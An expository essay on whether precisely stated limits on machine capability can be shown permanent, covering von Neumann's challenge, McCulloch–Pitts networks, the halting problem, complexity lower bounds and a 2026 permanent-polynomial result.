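# Can precisely stated limits on machine capability be shown to be permanent?

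## What it means to state a limit precisely and to call it permanent

The physicist Jaynes recalled in *Probability Theory* (2003) that the mathematician John von Neumann, giving a talk on computers at Princeton in 1948, told a doubter in the audience that if anyone said precisely what a machine cannot do, he could make a machine that did it. The doubter had claimed that machines could never think. Claims that some activity is permanently beyond machines are common, and they vary widely in precision and support. A few are theorems, while others rest on physics, on the record of machines built so far, or on a view of the human mind. In the sense relevant to von Neumann's challenge, a limit is a claim that machines of a stated class cannot do a stated task within stated resources. A limit is permanent if no later machine of any kind could overcome it.

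### Task, specification, procedure and checker

A task is a set of inputs together with what counts as a correct response to each. In sorting, the inputs are finite lists of numbers, and the correct response to 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 is 1, 1, 3, 4, 5. Nobody can write out every such pair, so programmers state a condition that the output must meet. In Software Foundations' *Insertion Sort*, a chapter of an online textbook on proving programs correct, the output must be in order and must be a permutation of the input, meaning that it contains the same items the same number of times. Both requirements are needed, because a program that always returned an empty list would always meet the first, and a program that returned its input unchanged would always meet the second. A specification is a complete and unambiguous statement of a task.

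The specification of sorting does not include a method for doing it. A step-by-step method is called a procedure, or algorithm, and sorting has many. *Insertion Sort, Correctly* (2024) compares one of them to the way card players sort a hand, taking one card at a time and putting it in its place among the cards already sorted. On the list above, 3 starts alone, 1 goes in front of it, 4 goes at the end, the other 1 goes next to the first, and 5 goes last.

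A checker is a procedure that decides whether a proposed answer is correct. It can check a sorted list without sorting anything, by confirming that no number is smaller than the one before it and that each number occurs as often in the output as in the input. The distinction hardly matters for sorting, since finding the answer and checking it are both easy, but for some other tasks people have an exact specification and a good way to check an answer, yet no usable procedure for finding one.

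### Turing machines and the Church–Turing thesis

A proof that no machine can do a task needs a definition of "machine" that covers machines nobody has built. The British mathematician Alan Turing gave the standard definition in 1936. A Turing machine has a tape divided into squares, a head that scans one square at a time, and a finite number of internal states. For each state and each symbol under the head, a finite table gives the symbol to write, the direction to move, and the next state.

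The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* includes an example of a machine that adds two numbers. The machine represents a number n by a row of n + 1 ones, so 3 + 4 appears on the tape as four ones, a zero, and five ones. It erases the leftmost one, moves right until it finds the zero, changes that to a one, then goes back and erases one more. Eight ones remain, which represent 7. Four working states are enough, however large the two numbers are.

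A Turing machine has unlimited tape and may run for any length of time. It can therefore compute things that no physical computer ever will, including some that would need more memory than all the atoms in the universe could supply. Because the model already allows for unlimited memory and time, a proof that no Turing machine can do a task also shows that more memory or time will not help.

Some Turing machines are universal, meaning that they can read the table of any other Turing machine from their own tape and then do what that machine would have done. Turing concluded in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) that, speed aside, nobody needs to design a new machine for each new job, because one machine with the right program will do. Questions about what machines can do therefore become questions about which programs exist. There are only as many programs as there are whole numbers,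 and there are far more infinite decimals than that, so most infinite decimals have no program that prints them. Some of these decimals are still well defined, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Turing* points out, so specifying something exactly does not guarantee that there is a procedure for producing it.

The Church–Turing thesis, which Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church advanced independently in the mid-1930s, connects Turing's tape machines to methods in general. The thesis is that a Turing machine can carry out every effective method. *The Church-Turing Thesis* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1997) defines a method as effective if it consists of finitely many exact instructions, reaches its result in finitely many steps, and requires no insight or ingenuity from a person working through it with pencil and paper. Turing did not think the thesis could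 be proved, and described a close relative of it as "something between a theorem and a definition", though some later logicians have disagreed with him. The evidence for the thesis is strong in either case. Church's definition was very different from Turing's but picked out exactly the same functions, and Turing also argued directly, from how much a human clerk can take in and alter at one moment, that a machine could do the clerk's work. Tamburrini (1998) observes in *Turing machines* that theorems about Turing machines count as absolute limits on computing agents only given the thesis.

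The Church-Turing thesis concerns what a person could compute by rote. Writers often confuse it with the stronger claim that a universal machine can simulate every finite physical system to any desired accuracy. The physicists David Deutsch and Stephen Wolfram published versions of this stronger claim in 1985. According to *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis* (2024), many physicists make a similar assumption, that a Turing machine could compute the future value of anything we can measure.

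That supposition could be wrong. Imagine a machine that takes one moment over its first step, half a moment over its second, a quarter over its third, and so on. It would complete infinitely many steps in two moments and could then do things that no Turing machine can. Such a machine is logically possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the thesis treats it as an open question whether physics rules out everything like it, and the candidates it lists include a computer that would exploit the slowing of time by gravity. So the step from "no Turing machine can do this" to "no device can do this" needs a premise about the physical world.

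### The four parts of a limit

A precisely stated limit has four parts: the class of machines, the task, the resources, and the error allowed. The usual textbook statement that sorting n items takes on the order of n log n steps doesn't specify all four. In full, the limit is that any procedure that learns about the items only by comparing two at a time, and that must sort every list of n items without error, needs on the order of n log n comparisons for some list.

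To prove the limit, suppose that a procedure sorts n different items by comparing two at a time. The items can arrive in n! orders (n × (n − 1) × … × 1), and the procedure has to distinguish them all, since each calls for a different rearrangement. A comparison has two outcomes, so k comparisons distinguish at most 2ᵏ orders. Hence 2ᵏ must be at least n!, and k must be at least log₂ n!, which grows like n log₂ n. Five items have 120 orders, and six comparisons distinguish at most 64, so some order requires a seventh. For a thousand items, the worst case requires at least 8,530 comparisons. Computer scientists call a result like this a lower bound, and they call the mathematical description of the machines it covers (here, those that only compare items) a model of computation.

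The limit disappears for a different class of machines. The lecture notes *Linear-Time Sorting* (MIT OpenCourseWare, 2011) present the bound alongside methods, such as counting sort, that sort small whole numbers in time proportional to n. To sort a thousand exam marks between 0 and 100, counting sort keeps 101 counters, goes through the marks once, adding one to the matching counter each time, and then writes out each mark from 0 to 100 as many times as it was counted. It never compares two marks, so the theorem still holds, but someone who remembered only that "sorting takes n log n" would have wrongly concluded that counting sort was impossible.

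The limit also depends on the task, the resources and the error allowed. If the task is only to find the largest item, n − 1 comparisons are enough. If resources are unlimited, there is no obstacle, since many comparison procedures sort correctly. If each item may end up as far from its proper place as a tenth of the list's length, a number of comparisons proportional to n is enough. The bound in Stanford's *Sorting Lower Bounds, Counting Sort, and Radix Sort* (2026) still applies to randomized procedures, provided they sort correctly.

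### The order of the quantifiers

"For every machine there is a task it fails" does not mean that there is a task every machine fails, just as "everybody has a mother" does not mean that somebody is everybody's mother. Even if every machine fails at some task, for every task there may still be a machine that does it.

In sequence prediction, a limit can be stated precisely and proved permanent. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg (2018) considered infinite sequences of 0s and 1s that some program can generate. A predictor is a program that takes the sequence so far and guesses the next symbol. It has learned the sequence if, from some point on, it is never wrong. Legg gave predictors unlimited time, storage and data.

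Every such sequence has a predictor, which counts the symbols seen so far, runs the program that generates the sequence one symbol further, and outputs that symbol.

Yet every predictor also has a sequence that defeats it. The first symbol is the opposite of the predictor's first guess, and each later symbol is the opposite of what the predictor guesses after seeing the symbols so far. The predictor is wrong every time, and because it is itself a program, a program can also generate the sequence. For example, if a predictor guesses 0 at the start and then always repeats the last symbol it saw, the sequence is 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, a simple alternating pattern that a slightly different predictor gets right. Logicians use the term "diagonal argument" for this kind of proof, which takes any given machine and builds a case on which that machine must fail.

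Belot (2020), in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, quotes the philosopher Hilary Putnam's point that for any learning machine, one can build another that learns everything the original can and also a regularity that the original cannot. No learner is therefore the best, though every regularity can be learned by some machine. A similar result holds for learning from labelled examples. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) quotes a textbook theorem that every learner fails at some task that another learner can master.

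Belot's own results also show how much the allowed error can matter. They consider all infinite sequences, including those that no program generates. If a predictor must eventually stop making mistakes, any given method succeeds on only countably many sequences, meaning no more than there are whole numbers. If mistakes may continue forever but must become vanishingly rare, a method succeeds on uncountably many, though Belot proves that its failures are still incomparably more common by a topological measure of size.

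Knowing that a machine exists for every task is less reassuring than it sounds. Legg's predictor for a sequence contains the program that generates that sequence, so whoever writes the predictor must already know the answer. A predictor's length must also grow with the range of sequences it can learn, since one that can learn every sequence generated by programs of up to n bits must itself be at least roughly n bits long.

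Whether a limit exists also depends on how the task is defined. If predicting each sequence counts as a separate task, each task has a machine that can do it, but no machine can do the single task of learning to predict every sequence that a program can generate. The halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program will ever stop, is similar. No Turing machine is right about every program, but for any single program the answer is either yes or no, and a machine that prints only that word is right about that program. Turing relied on this in 1950 when he remarked that a person who catches one machine in an unavoidable error has triumphed over that machine, not over all machines.

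### Grounds for calling a limit permanent

The strongest basis for calling a limit permanent is a proof that covers all machines. Legg's construction starts from any predictor, so it applies to predictors nobody has thought of yet. The only ways around such a proof are to change one of the four parts of the limit or to find a device that no Turing machine can simulate.

Some people appeal to physical law to argue that a limit is permanent, which makes the limit only as secure as the physics they assume. In 1980 the logician Robin Gandy argued that a Turing machine can calculate whatever a discrete, deterministic device can, assuming, among other things, that the device's parts have a minimum size and its signals a maximum speed. He noted that the conclusion fails in Newton's mechanics, where rigid rods can be any length and messengers can travel at any speed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of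 Philosophy also describes hypothetical devices that don't satisfy his assumptions.

A proof about one design can be as rigorous as a proof about all machines but cover far less. The n log n lower bound will always hold for comparison sorting, but counting sort can beat it because it doesn't sort by comparing elements.

An unproved conjecture gives weaker support for a limit than a proof does. Computer scientists usually assume, without proof, that P ≠ NP, which means roughly that some tasks whose solutions can be checked quickly cannot be solved quickly. Limits that depend on such a hardness assumption are conditional, and finding a single fast procedure could remove them.

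Turing suspected that most claims of the form "you will never make a machine do X" rest on repeated failure so far. People had seen thousands of machines, each ugly and useful for one narrow purpose, and concluded that all machines must be like that, when many of the defects came from a lack of storage. He compared them to English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. Repeated failure is some evidence, but only about the machines people have tried.

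Philosophical arguments are harder to classify because some set a condition other than performance. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson held in 1949 that a machine would equal a brain only when it wrote a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt. Good sonnets alone, however many, would not meet that condition. The condition also may not describe a task, if a task is a set of inputs with a correct response to each.

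### Four positions

People who have thought about permanent limits mostly hold one of four views. Von Neumann held that describing exactly what a machine cannot do makes the limit removable. Many logicians and computer scientists reply that some exactly described tasks are provably impossible for any machine. Some philosophers and mathematicians accept those proofs but argue that the limits apply only to machines and not to people, so the human mind cannot be a machine. Others give the theorems little weight and hold that nobody can describe human understanding and skill precisely enough for anyone to build them.

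## The view that describing a limit precisely makes it removable

The remark most often quoted for this view, von Neumann's reply to the doubter at Princeton, is known only from the memory of Jaynes, who heard the talk. The exchange reached print in 2003, after Jaynes had died, in a book that G. Larry Bretthorst edited. As Jaynes remembered it, the reply ended, "then I can always make a machine which will do just that!" He may have misremembered the wording after half a century. Von Neumann argued for the same view at length in a lecture that same September and published the text, which is better evidence that he held it.

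In Jaynes's version of the remark, machines still cannot perform two kinds of operation: those that we cannot describe in detail, and those that no finite number of steps would complete. Writing out every digit of π is an example of the second kind, even though the task is exactly specified. The phrase "in detail" is ambiguous. If it means listing the steps, the challenge is nearly trivial, since an exact list of steps is already a program. It is harder to say whether specifying the result without the steps is enough.

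Jaynes expected some readers to object by citing Kurt Gödel, who proved in 1931 that any consistent system of axioms and mechanical rules strong enough for arithmetic leaves some statements neither provable nor refutable. His whole answer was that the human brain exists and "does it". If "it" is thinking, this rebuts the claim that Gödel's theorem prevents a physical object from thinking, but it doesn't answer someone who doubts that the brain follows fixed rules. It also gives no reason to expect a brain or a machine to do the particular tasks that such theorems are about. Jaynes seems to have had only thinking in mind, because he concluded that the only real obstacle to building thinking machines is that we don't know exactly what thinking consists of.

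Much of Jaynes's book tries to remove part of that obstacle. A policeman hears a burglar alarm, sees a masked man climb out through a jeweller's broken window with a bag of jewellery, and decides at once that the man is dishonest. This conclusion does not follow by deduction, because the man could be the owner on his way home from a masquerade party. Jaynes set out to state rules for this kind of plausible reasoning, and pointed out that anyone who has such rules can program a computer to follow them. The computer could then weigh 100 similar hypotheses against 10,000 observations, which unaided common sense cannot do. To make the rules precise, he limited his imaginary robot to unambiguous propositions that are either true or false, so it can consider whether Beethoven and Berlioz ever met but not, at first, whether Beethoven's music is better. He also said he was not trying to reproduce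 real human brains. A critic could fairly ask whether the robot reasons as the policeman does or in some more orderly way.

### The argument of the Hixon lecture

Von Neumann's *The General and Logical Theory of Automata* is a lightly edited version of the lecture he gave on 20 September 1948 at the Hixon Symposium in Pasadena, to an audience that included psychologists and neurophysiologists. He told them that people had often claimed the nervous system does things too complicated for any ordinary mechanism. Some had gone further, naming particular functions and claiming that no mechanism could perform them even though they were completely described.

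Von Neumann thought that a theorem had already refuted this stronger claim. *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (McCulloch and Pitts, 1943) studied networks of idealised nerve cells. As von Neumann read its result, anything that someone can put completely and unambiguously into words "is ipso facto realizable by a suitable finite neural network". The converse also holds, because a finite network's wiring diagram completely describes what the network does. On this reading, the behaviours that people can describe completely are the same as those that finite networks can produce. If he was right, a doubter has to describe the missing ability completely to state a limit, but a network can do anything described that way.

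### From a table to a network

The proof works by construction. Each idealised cell, or unit, has a threshold of 1 or 2 and two types of input, excitatory and inhibitory. A unit fires if it receives at least as many excitatory pulses at once as its threshold and no inhibitory pulses. After a fixed delay it sends out a pulse, which can go to any number of other units or back to itself. Von Neumann warned his audience that real neurons are much more complicated, but the argument holds as long as some parts behave this way, as vacuum tubes and relays can.

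Suppose that the output should be on when exactly two of three inputs, A, B and C, are on. The whole task fits in a table with eight rows:

| A | B | C | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | off | off |
| on | off | off | off |
| off | on | off | off |
| off | off | on | off |
| on | on | off | **on** |
| on | off | on | **on** |
| off | on | on | **on** |
| on | on | on | off |

The output should be "on" in three rows, and each of these rows gets its own unit of threshold 2. Each unit has a different one of A, B and C as its inhibitory input and the other two as excitatory inputs. All three units send their pulses to a fourth unit, of threshold 1, which produces the output.

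If A and B are on and C is off, the A-and-B unit receives two excitatory pulses and no inhibitory pulse, so it fires and sets off the output unit. If all three inputs are on, every threshold-2 unit receives an inhibitory pulse, so none fires. If only A is on, no unit receives the two excitatory pulses it needs. The right answer always appears two delays after the inputs arrive.

The same method works for any finite table. For each row with an "on" in the output column, the builder adds a detector that takes excitatory pulses from the inputs that are on in that row and inhibitory pulses from those that are off. All the detectors feed one unit of threshold 1. A row with more than two inputs on needs several of von Neumann's units. For four inputs, two units of threshold 2 each check a pair, and another checks that both have fired. Extra units that pass a pulse along can make the signals arrive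 together. If the task has several outputs, the builder makes one network for each.

No detector built this way can respond to the row in which every input is off, because a unit that receives no excitatory pulse never fires. McCulloch and Pitts wrote this exception into their theorem on networks without loops. Adding a loop removes the exception. A unit of threshold 1 that sends its pulse back to itself keeps firing once started, so it can supply the missing excitatory pulse to a detector that every real input inhibits.

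Networks can also respond to the order of events. McCulloch and Pitts used the example of an illusion in which a cold object feels hot if it touches the skin for a moment, but cold if it stays longer. They wrote formulas for when each sensation should occur. The neuron for heat fires if the heat receptor fired one step earlier, or if the cold receptor fired three steps earlier and then stopped. The neuron for cold fires if the cold receptor fired on both of the last two steps. Two intermediate units are enough to connect the receptors to these neurons. The network follows the formulas exactly, including one consequence that McCulloch and Pitts don't mention. They describe a longer touch as producing only cold, but by their formula the heat neuron also fires three steps after any cold touch ends. They did point out that other networks could produce the same illusion, so a network that fits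 the description need not be the one in the skin and brain.

The view is therefore correct for any task with a finite table, and the proof does not depend on what the table is about. The entries could concern arithmetic, medical diagnosis, or replies to every possible conversation of limited length, as in a thought experiment by the philosopher Ned Block. Someone who writes out the whole table and declares that no machine could follow it is wrong, because the table itself specifies how to build one.

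### The cost of the table and the reach of the theorem

The blueprint may be useless in practice because it can require too many detectors. A task with n yes-or-no inputs has a table of 2ⁿ rows, and any row may need its own detector. Twenty inputs give about a million rows. Three hundred inputs, enough for a black-and-white picture 20 squares wide and 15 high, give about 2 × 10⁹⁰. That is about twenty billion rows for every atom in the observable universe, using the usual estimate of 10⁸⁰ atoms.

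Some of these tables have far smaller networks. Suppose the output should be on when an odd number of the 300 inputs are on. The output is then on in half the rows, but a network of only about 900 units can compute it. Three units can test whether exactly one of two signals is on, and the network repeats that test on pairs of inputs, then on pairs of results. The network can be this small because the task has a regularity. Most tables have no such regularity, because there are vastly more tables with 300 inputs than there are networks small enough for people to build.

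The theorem also covers less than von Neumann's phrase "anything that can be exhaustively and unambiguously described". A task with infinitely many possible inputs can have a short, exact specification but no finite table, and no Turing machine can perform some of these tasks. McCulloch and Pitts stated that their networks alone compute less than Turing machines and match them only with a tape attached. Piccinini (2004), in *The First Computational Theory of Mind and Brain*, found that later writers often credit them with showing that the networks can compute anything a Turing machine can, a mistake that McCulloch helped to spread. They had proved no results about computing power and had only said that such results were easy to show. The logician Stephen Kleene later worked out exactly what the networks can do. A network of m units can keep track of whether it has received an odd or even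 number of pulses, but because it has at most 2ᵐ patterns of firing, it cannot check whether two runs of pulses are equally long when the runs can be any length.

Von Neumann is unlikely to have overlooked this. Later in the lecture he mentioned Turing's theorems on the decision problem of logic, which include a proof that no machine can do a certain exactly specified task, but said he would not go into them. His subject was the nervous system, which has finitely many cells and operates for a limited time. His argument is strongest for the behaviour of an organism, where the restriction to finite tables matters little.

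### Supposed limits that gave way to a precise statement

The lecture contains a good example of this view. Von Neumann observed that people tend to assume a machine can only make things simpler than itself, because it would have to contain both a complete description of what it builds and the equipment to carry out that description. By this reasoning, no machine could copy itself. Yet living things reproduce, and their descendants have become more complicated over long periods of evolution, so he tried to state the problem rigorously.

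The supposed limit on machines reproducing themselves had seemed convincing only while it was vague. Von Neumann imagined a reservoir in which about a dozen kinds of elementary part float in large numbers. Machine A builds whatever a coded instruction describes, and machine B copies any instruction. A control mechanism, C, has A build the object and B copy the instruction, then puts the copy into the new object and releases it. A, B and C together form a machine, D. When D is given the instruction that describes D, it builds another D and inserts a copy of the instruction, so the offspring is identical to the parent. The instruction does not have to contain a description of itself, because the machine uses it twice, first following it and then copying it.

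In the discussion afterwards the biologist Paul Weiss proposed another limit. He argued that a builder can provide for the errors he foresees, but the nervous system recovers from injuries that nobody could have foreseen. Von Neumann answered that a builder needs to foresee only the general type of error. A circuit that works as long as every resistor stays within 10 per cent of its design value will survive any disturbance that keeps them in that range, even one nobody foresaw. He had also calculated how much protection simple repetition gives. A machine that errs once in 10¹⁰ operations will make about 100 errors in a problem that takes 10¹² operations, which makes it useless. If three such machines compare results after every operation and continue with the majority's answer, the chance of failure over the whole problem falls to about one in 33 million. Brains in 1948 still tolerated a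 much wider range of damage than machines did, but that is a difference of degree, and engineers can work on it.

In 1950 Turing addressed a longer list under the heading "Arguments from Various Disabilities". Critics had said that no machine would ever be kind, have a sense of humour, fall in love, learn from experience, make mistakes, be the subject of its own thought, or enjoy strawberries and cream. They usually gave no reasons, and Turing thought the claims came from long experience of single-purpose machines. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, he granted that many people find such machines a powerful argument against machine thought, but said that a mathematical logician does not, knowing that machines that do something very close to thinking are possible in theory. In the 1950 paper he also recalled that a few years earlier, when few people had heard of digital computers,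 it was easy to provoke disbelief by listing what they could do without explaining how they were built.

This explains why people might believe such claims on bad grounds, but it does not show that the claims are false. Turing's stronger replies examine what individual claims mean. He argued that the complaint that machines cannot make mistakes confuses two kinds of error. An abstract machine cannot malfunction, by definition, but it can reach a false conclusion. A machine could be built to type only "0 = 1", and one that draws general conclusions from experience is bound to be wrong occasionally. He treated the complaint that machines' behaviour lacks variety as a complaint about limited storage, since even a thousand digits of storage had been very rare until shortly before he wrote. He also argued that a machine can be the subject of its own thought, in that it can help to write its own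 programs or predict the effect of changes to its own structure.

Kindness and love are harder to reduce to a table. Turing also noticed that describing a machine's method seldom persuades critics, because they feel that any method a machine could use must be "rather base". Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, described similar reasoning in *Why People Think Computers Can't*. Most people suppose that creativity is a gift nobody can explain and that whatever a machine does can be explained, so they conclude that no machine could create. Someone who reasons like this will treat every successful explanation as evidence that the thing explained was not real creativity. Von Neumann's challenge cannot persuade such a person, because they no longer claim that there is a stated task machines cannot do.

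### Von Neumann's two reservations

The physiologist Ralph Gerard asked at the symposium whether there was a catch in having to put the problem into words first. Von Neumann admitted that this was the real difficulty. He thought that in ten or twenty years people might be able to describe everything the central nervous system visibly does, and could then use the McCulloch–Pitts method to draw a network that did the same. But he suspected that the network would be much larger than the brain, and might even be too large for the physical universe. "Haven't we lost the true problem in the process?" he asked. He thought the problem worth solving was to find a network that fits inside a skull, runs on the body's energy supply, and can develop under the control of genes.

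He had figures to show how far off that was. By his estimate the brain had about 10¹⁰ neurons, while the largest computers had about 20,000 switching elements. One of them, the ENIAC, weighed 30 tons and used 150 kilowatts. A vacuum tube took up about a billion times the volume of a nerve cell. He blamed the gap partly on inferior materials and partly on the lack of a proper theory. Logicians had asked whether a result could be reached in finitely many steps, but hardly ever how many. The number matters for real machines because any component may fail at any step, and a calculation of 10¹² operations requires a chance of failure well below one in 10¹² at each. The McCulloch–Pitts theorem belongs to this older kind of logic, since it guarantees a finite network but does not state its size. It therefore cannot refute a claim that no machine of a brain's size and power consumption can do some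 task.

His other reservation was about the description itself. He was sure that people can describe any single piece of behaviour, and called the denial of this "a form of logical mysticism", but he was much less sure that they can describe behaviour as a whole. It is easy to say how an organism might recognise triangles with straight sides, but people also recognise triangles with curved or incomplete sides, and triangles suggested only by a patch of shading. Each addition makes the description longer, and a complete catalogue might have no definite boundary. Triangles are also a tiny part of visual analogy, his term for what people do when they see that one thing looks like another. Nobody could say whether a description of that would fill thousands of volumes, millions, or some impractical number.

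Von Neumann suggested that the simplest description of visual analogy might be the wiring of the visual part of the brain. The equivalence between descriptions and networks would still hold, but it would no longer help anyone build the network. In simple cases, an engineer can get from a short description to a network. Here the network would be shorter than any account of what it does, so an engineer who asked for the specification would receive a diagram of the brain. Others at the symposium already felt the lack of specifications in their own work. McCulloch envied von Neumann for dealing with machines whose purpose he knew from the start, while psychiatrists had to study what McCulloch called "an alien, or enemy's, machine". The psychologist Ward Halstead said that virtually no class of behaviour could yet be described with comparable precision.

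When Gerard asked whether he meant that some problems are unformulated, von Neumann answered that there may be problems that "cannot be formulated with our present logical techniques". Better techniques might change that, but even without them, a machine might still be able to see as people do. If the visual brain works like a finite network, as von Neumann assumed for the lecture, a copy of its wiring would see in the same way, and a machine might also learn to see without anyone having described how.

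## The view that some limits are proved for every possible machine

Von Neumann's challenge, taken literally, has a counterexample that he knew about, the halting problem. The task is to take the text of any program and an input, and print "stops" if the program eventually stops on that input or "runs forever" if it does not. Programmers would like to know this in advance because a program that will run forever looks just like one that needs a little more time. Each case has exactly one correct answer, but no Turing machine can give the correct answer in every case.

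In 1936 Turing proved a theorem closely related to this one, about whether a machine goes on printing digits forever. The computer scientist Christopher Strachey published a version about programs in 1965, and recalled that Turing had explained it to him in a railway carriage.

### Why no program can solve the halting problem

Suppose a program, H, does the task. H takes the text of a program and an input for that program, and after a finite time it always prints the right answer. A program's text is a string of symbols, so it can serve as an input, even to the program itself. For example, a word-counting program can count the words in its own text.

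Anyone who has H can add a few lines to it to make another program, D. D takes the text of any program p and does the following:

1. It uses H to find out whether p stops when p's input is its own text.
2. If H prints "stops", D goes into an endless loop.
3. If H prints "runs forever", D stops.

When D runs on its own text, H has to print an answer about whether D stops on that input. If H prints "stops", D loops forever, and if H prints "runs forever", D stops, so H is wrong either way. H was supposed to be right every time, so no such program exists.

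Suppose, for example, that H runs the given program for a million steps and prints "runs forever" if it has not stopped by then. When D runs on its own text, it first calls H, which starts simulating D. The simulated D also calls H first, and that call takes more than a million steps, so it is still unfinished when the original H reaches its limit. H then prints "runs forever", and D stops, which makes H's answer wrong. Raising the limit to a billion steps does not help, because D calls H and therefore takes longer too.

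This is a diagonal argument, like Legg's proof that for every predictor there is a sequence it fails to predict. It doesn't depend on how H works, so it applies to a neural network, a program that learns from experience, and a quantum computer, which a Turing machine can simulate, though slowly.

Half of the task is easy, because a machine can run the given program and print "stops" when the program stops. This gives the right answer for every program that stops. If the program runs forever, the machine never prints anything, and no rule for when to stop waiting is right for every program.

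Jaynes's version of the challenge exempts operations that no finite number of steps would complete. That exception fits tasks with an infinite output, such as writing out π, but each answer here is only a word or two. If the exception also covers every task without a general method, the challenge becomes the tautology that machines can do whatever machines can do.

### Rice's theorem

The halting problem is one of many problems that no procedure can solve for every program. The mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether the program has a given property, if the property concerns what the program computes and some programs have it while others don't.

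Sorting correctly is such a property. Suppose a procedure could determine whether any given program sorts correctly. To find out whether a program p stops on an input x, one could write a new program that takes a list, runs p on x, discards the result, and then sorts the list by insertion. If p stops on x, the new program sorts every list correctly. If p runs forever, the new program never sorts the list. The procedure's answer about the new program would therefore show whether p stops on x. This is the halting problem, which no procedure can solve for all programs and inputs. The proof for other such properties is much the same, with different code in place of the insertion sort.

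By Rice's theorem, no general method can check whether a program sorts, even though checking whether a list is sorted is easy. The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as its length, or questions about a fixed amount of time, such as whether a program stops within a thousand steps. People can still prove that a particular program is correct, as the Software Foundations textbook does for insertion sort.

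### A table for every finite set of programs

For any finite set of cases, some machine still gives the right answers, because a McCulloch–Pitts network can implement any finite table. A table of yes-or-no answers for a thousand programs, each with an input, can be filled in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways, and one of them is right.

No general method can produce these tables. If a procedure could take any number n and produce the correct table for all programs of up to n symbols, anyone could solve the halting problem by producing the table for a program's length and looking up that program's row.

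Little extra information is needed to work out which programs on a list eventually stop. Suppose somebody knows only that exactly 600,000 of a million programs do. They can run all the programs side by side, a step at a time, until 600,000 have stopped, and then conclude that the rest will run forever. This count takes up only 20 binary digits, but it is enough to determine all million answers. No general method can produce such counts, because that method would also solve the halting problem.

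People do complete some tables, with a lot of work. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge finished the one for Turing machines with five states and two symbols that start on a blank tape. The group proved that if any of these nearly 17 trillion machines ever stops, it does so within 47,176,870 steps. Anyone can now find out whether one of them stops by running it for that many steps.

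A single row can also be very hard to fill in. For example, a program of only a few lines can search for positive whole numbers a, b, c and n, with n greater than 2, such that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ, and stop if it finds any. It never stops, but proving this took more than 350 years, from Pierre de Fermat's note in about 1637 to Andrew Wiles's proof in the 1990s.

### Tasks that need more time

No machine can do an undecidable task, even with unlimited time. Other theorems concern tasks that a machine can do, but not quickly. The basic one is the time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965. Roughly, it states that machines given enough extra time can always do some tasks that they could not do in the original time.

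The proof uses a version of D with a clock. The task is to read the text of a program n symbols long and print "no" if that program prints "yes" within n² steps when run on its own text, and "yes" otherwise. A machine can do this by imitating the program for n² steps and then printing the opposite answer. Imitating each step takes some extra work, but n⁴ steps are enough for long texts.

Suppose a program M could do the task within n² steps on every text. When M runs on its own text, the correct answer is the opposite of whatever M prints, "yes" or "no", so M gets it wrong. No program can therefore do the task within n² steps, though a slower one can. The same argument works for other time limits, and shows that some tasks machines can do require time that grows exponentially with the size of the input.

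Some familiar tasks are as hard as those built to defeat fast programs. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that deciding who wins from a given chess position, on a board of n by n squares, takes exponential time in the worst case. Their proof translates other exponential-time tasks into chess positions, so a fast procedure for chess would give a fast procedure for all of them, which the hierarchy theorem rules out. Their result does not apply to ordinary chess, because an 8 by 8 board has finitely many positions, so a table of correct answers exists, however impractical.

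For most tasks that people want done faster, no proof of this kind is known. The best-known gap is that no one has proved whether P equals NP.

### The permanent polynomial

On 23 November 2026 Anthropic proved a lower bound for the permanent polynomial that complexity theorists had wanted since 1979, and OpenAI proved it a few hours later. The polynomial's name has nothing to do with permanent limits. To compute it for a square table of numbers, one takes every possible way of choosing one entry from each row so that no two share a column, multiplies the entries in each choice, and adds up the products.

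The determinant, taught in linear algebra, uses the same products as the permanent polynomial but subtracts half of them. *What VP ≠ VNP Means (In 3 Minutes)* (Gil, 2026) works through the table with rows 1 2 3, 4 5 6 and 7 8 9. Its six products are 45, 48, 72, 84, 96 and 105. They add up to 450, the permanent's value, but with the determinant's signs they cancel to 0.

A table with 30 rows has about 2.7 × 10³² products, so nobody would compute either quantity this way. Subtracting a multiple of one row from another leaves the determinant unchanged, so a person can turn most entries into zeros and find the determinant in a number of steps proportional to n³. The same operation changes the permanent polynomial's value, and nobody has found a comparably fast method for computing it.

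In 1979 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured that there is none. His model of computation was the algebraic circuit, which starts from the entries of the table and any constants. Each gate adds or multiplies two results that are already available, and the circuit's size is the number of gates. Lance Fortnow defines the classes VP and VNP in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. A family of polynomials, one for each n, belongs to VP if the number of variables, the degree and the size of the smallest circuit all stay below some fixed power of n. The determinant belongs to VP.

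VNP allows a large sum on top. Take a family in VP and designate some of its variables as extra. Substitute 0s and 1s for the extra variables in every possible combination, and add up the results. With 50 extra variables there are 2⁵⁰ combinations, about a quadrillion, so a polynomial in VNP can be easy to write down and still take far too long to compute term by term. The permanent polynomial belongs to VNP, and Valiant showed that if it had small circuits, everything else in VNP would have them too. (This excludes arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0. There, adding and subtracting are the same, so the permanent polynomial is just the determinant.)

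Anthropic proved that circuits for the permanent polynomial need at least 2 to the power c(log n)^(4/3) gates, for some constant c. OpenAI's bound has 5/4 in place of 4/3. Anthropic's expression equals n to the power c(log n)^(1/3), so the exponent eventually passes any fixed number, but it grows very slowly. If c were 1, with logarithms to base 2, the exponent would reach 3 when n is about 134 million, and 10 when n is 2¹⁰⁰⁰. According to Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), the best known circuits have about 2ⁿ gates. The theorem therefore rules out a practical general formula only for enormous tables, and leaves a very wide range of possible circuit sizes.

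Both proofs end with a diagonal argument, which Aaronson calls "the oldest trick in the book". Anthropic's proof divides the problem into two cases and uses the diagonal argument for only one of them. Both companies released versions that a computer has checked line by line in Lean, a language for writing formal proofs.

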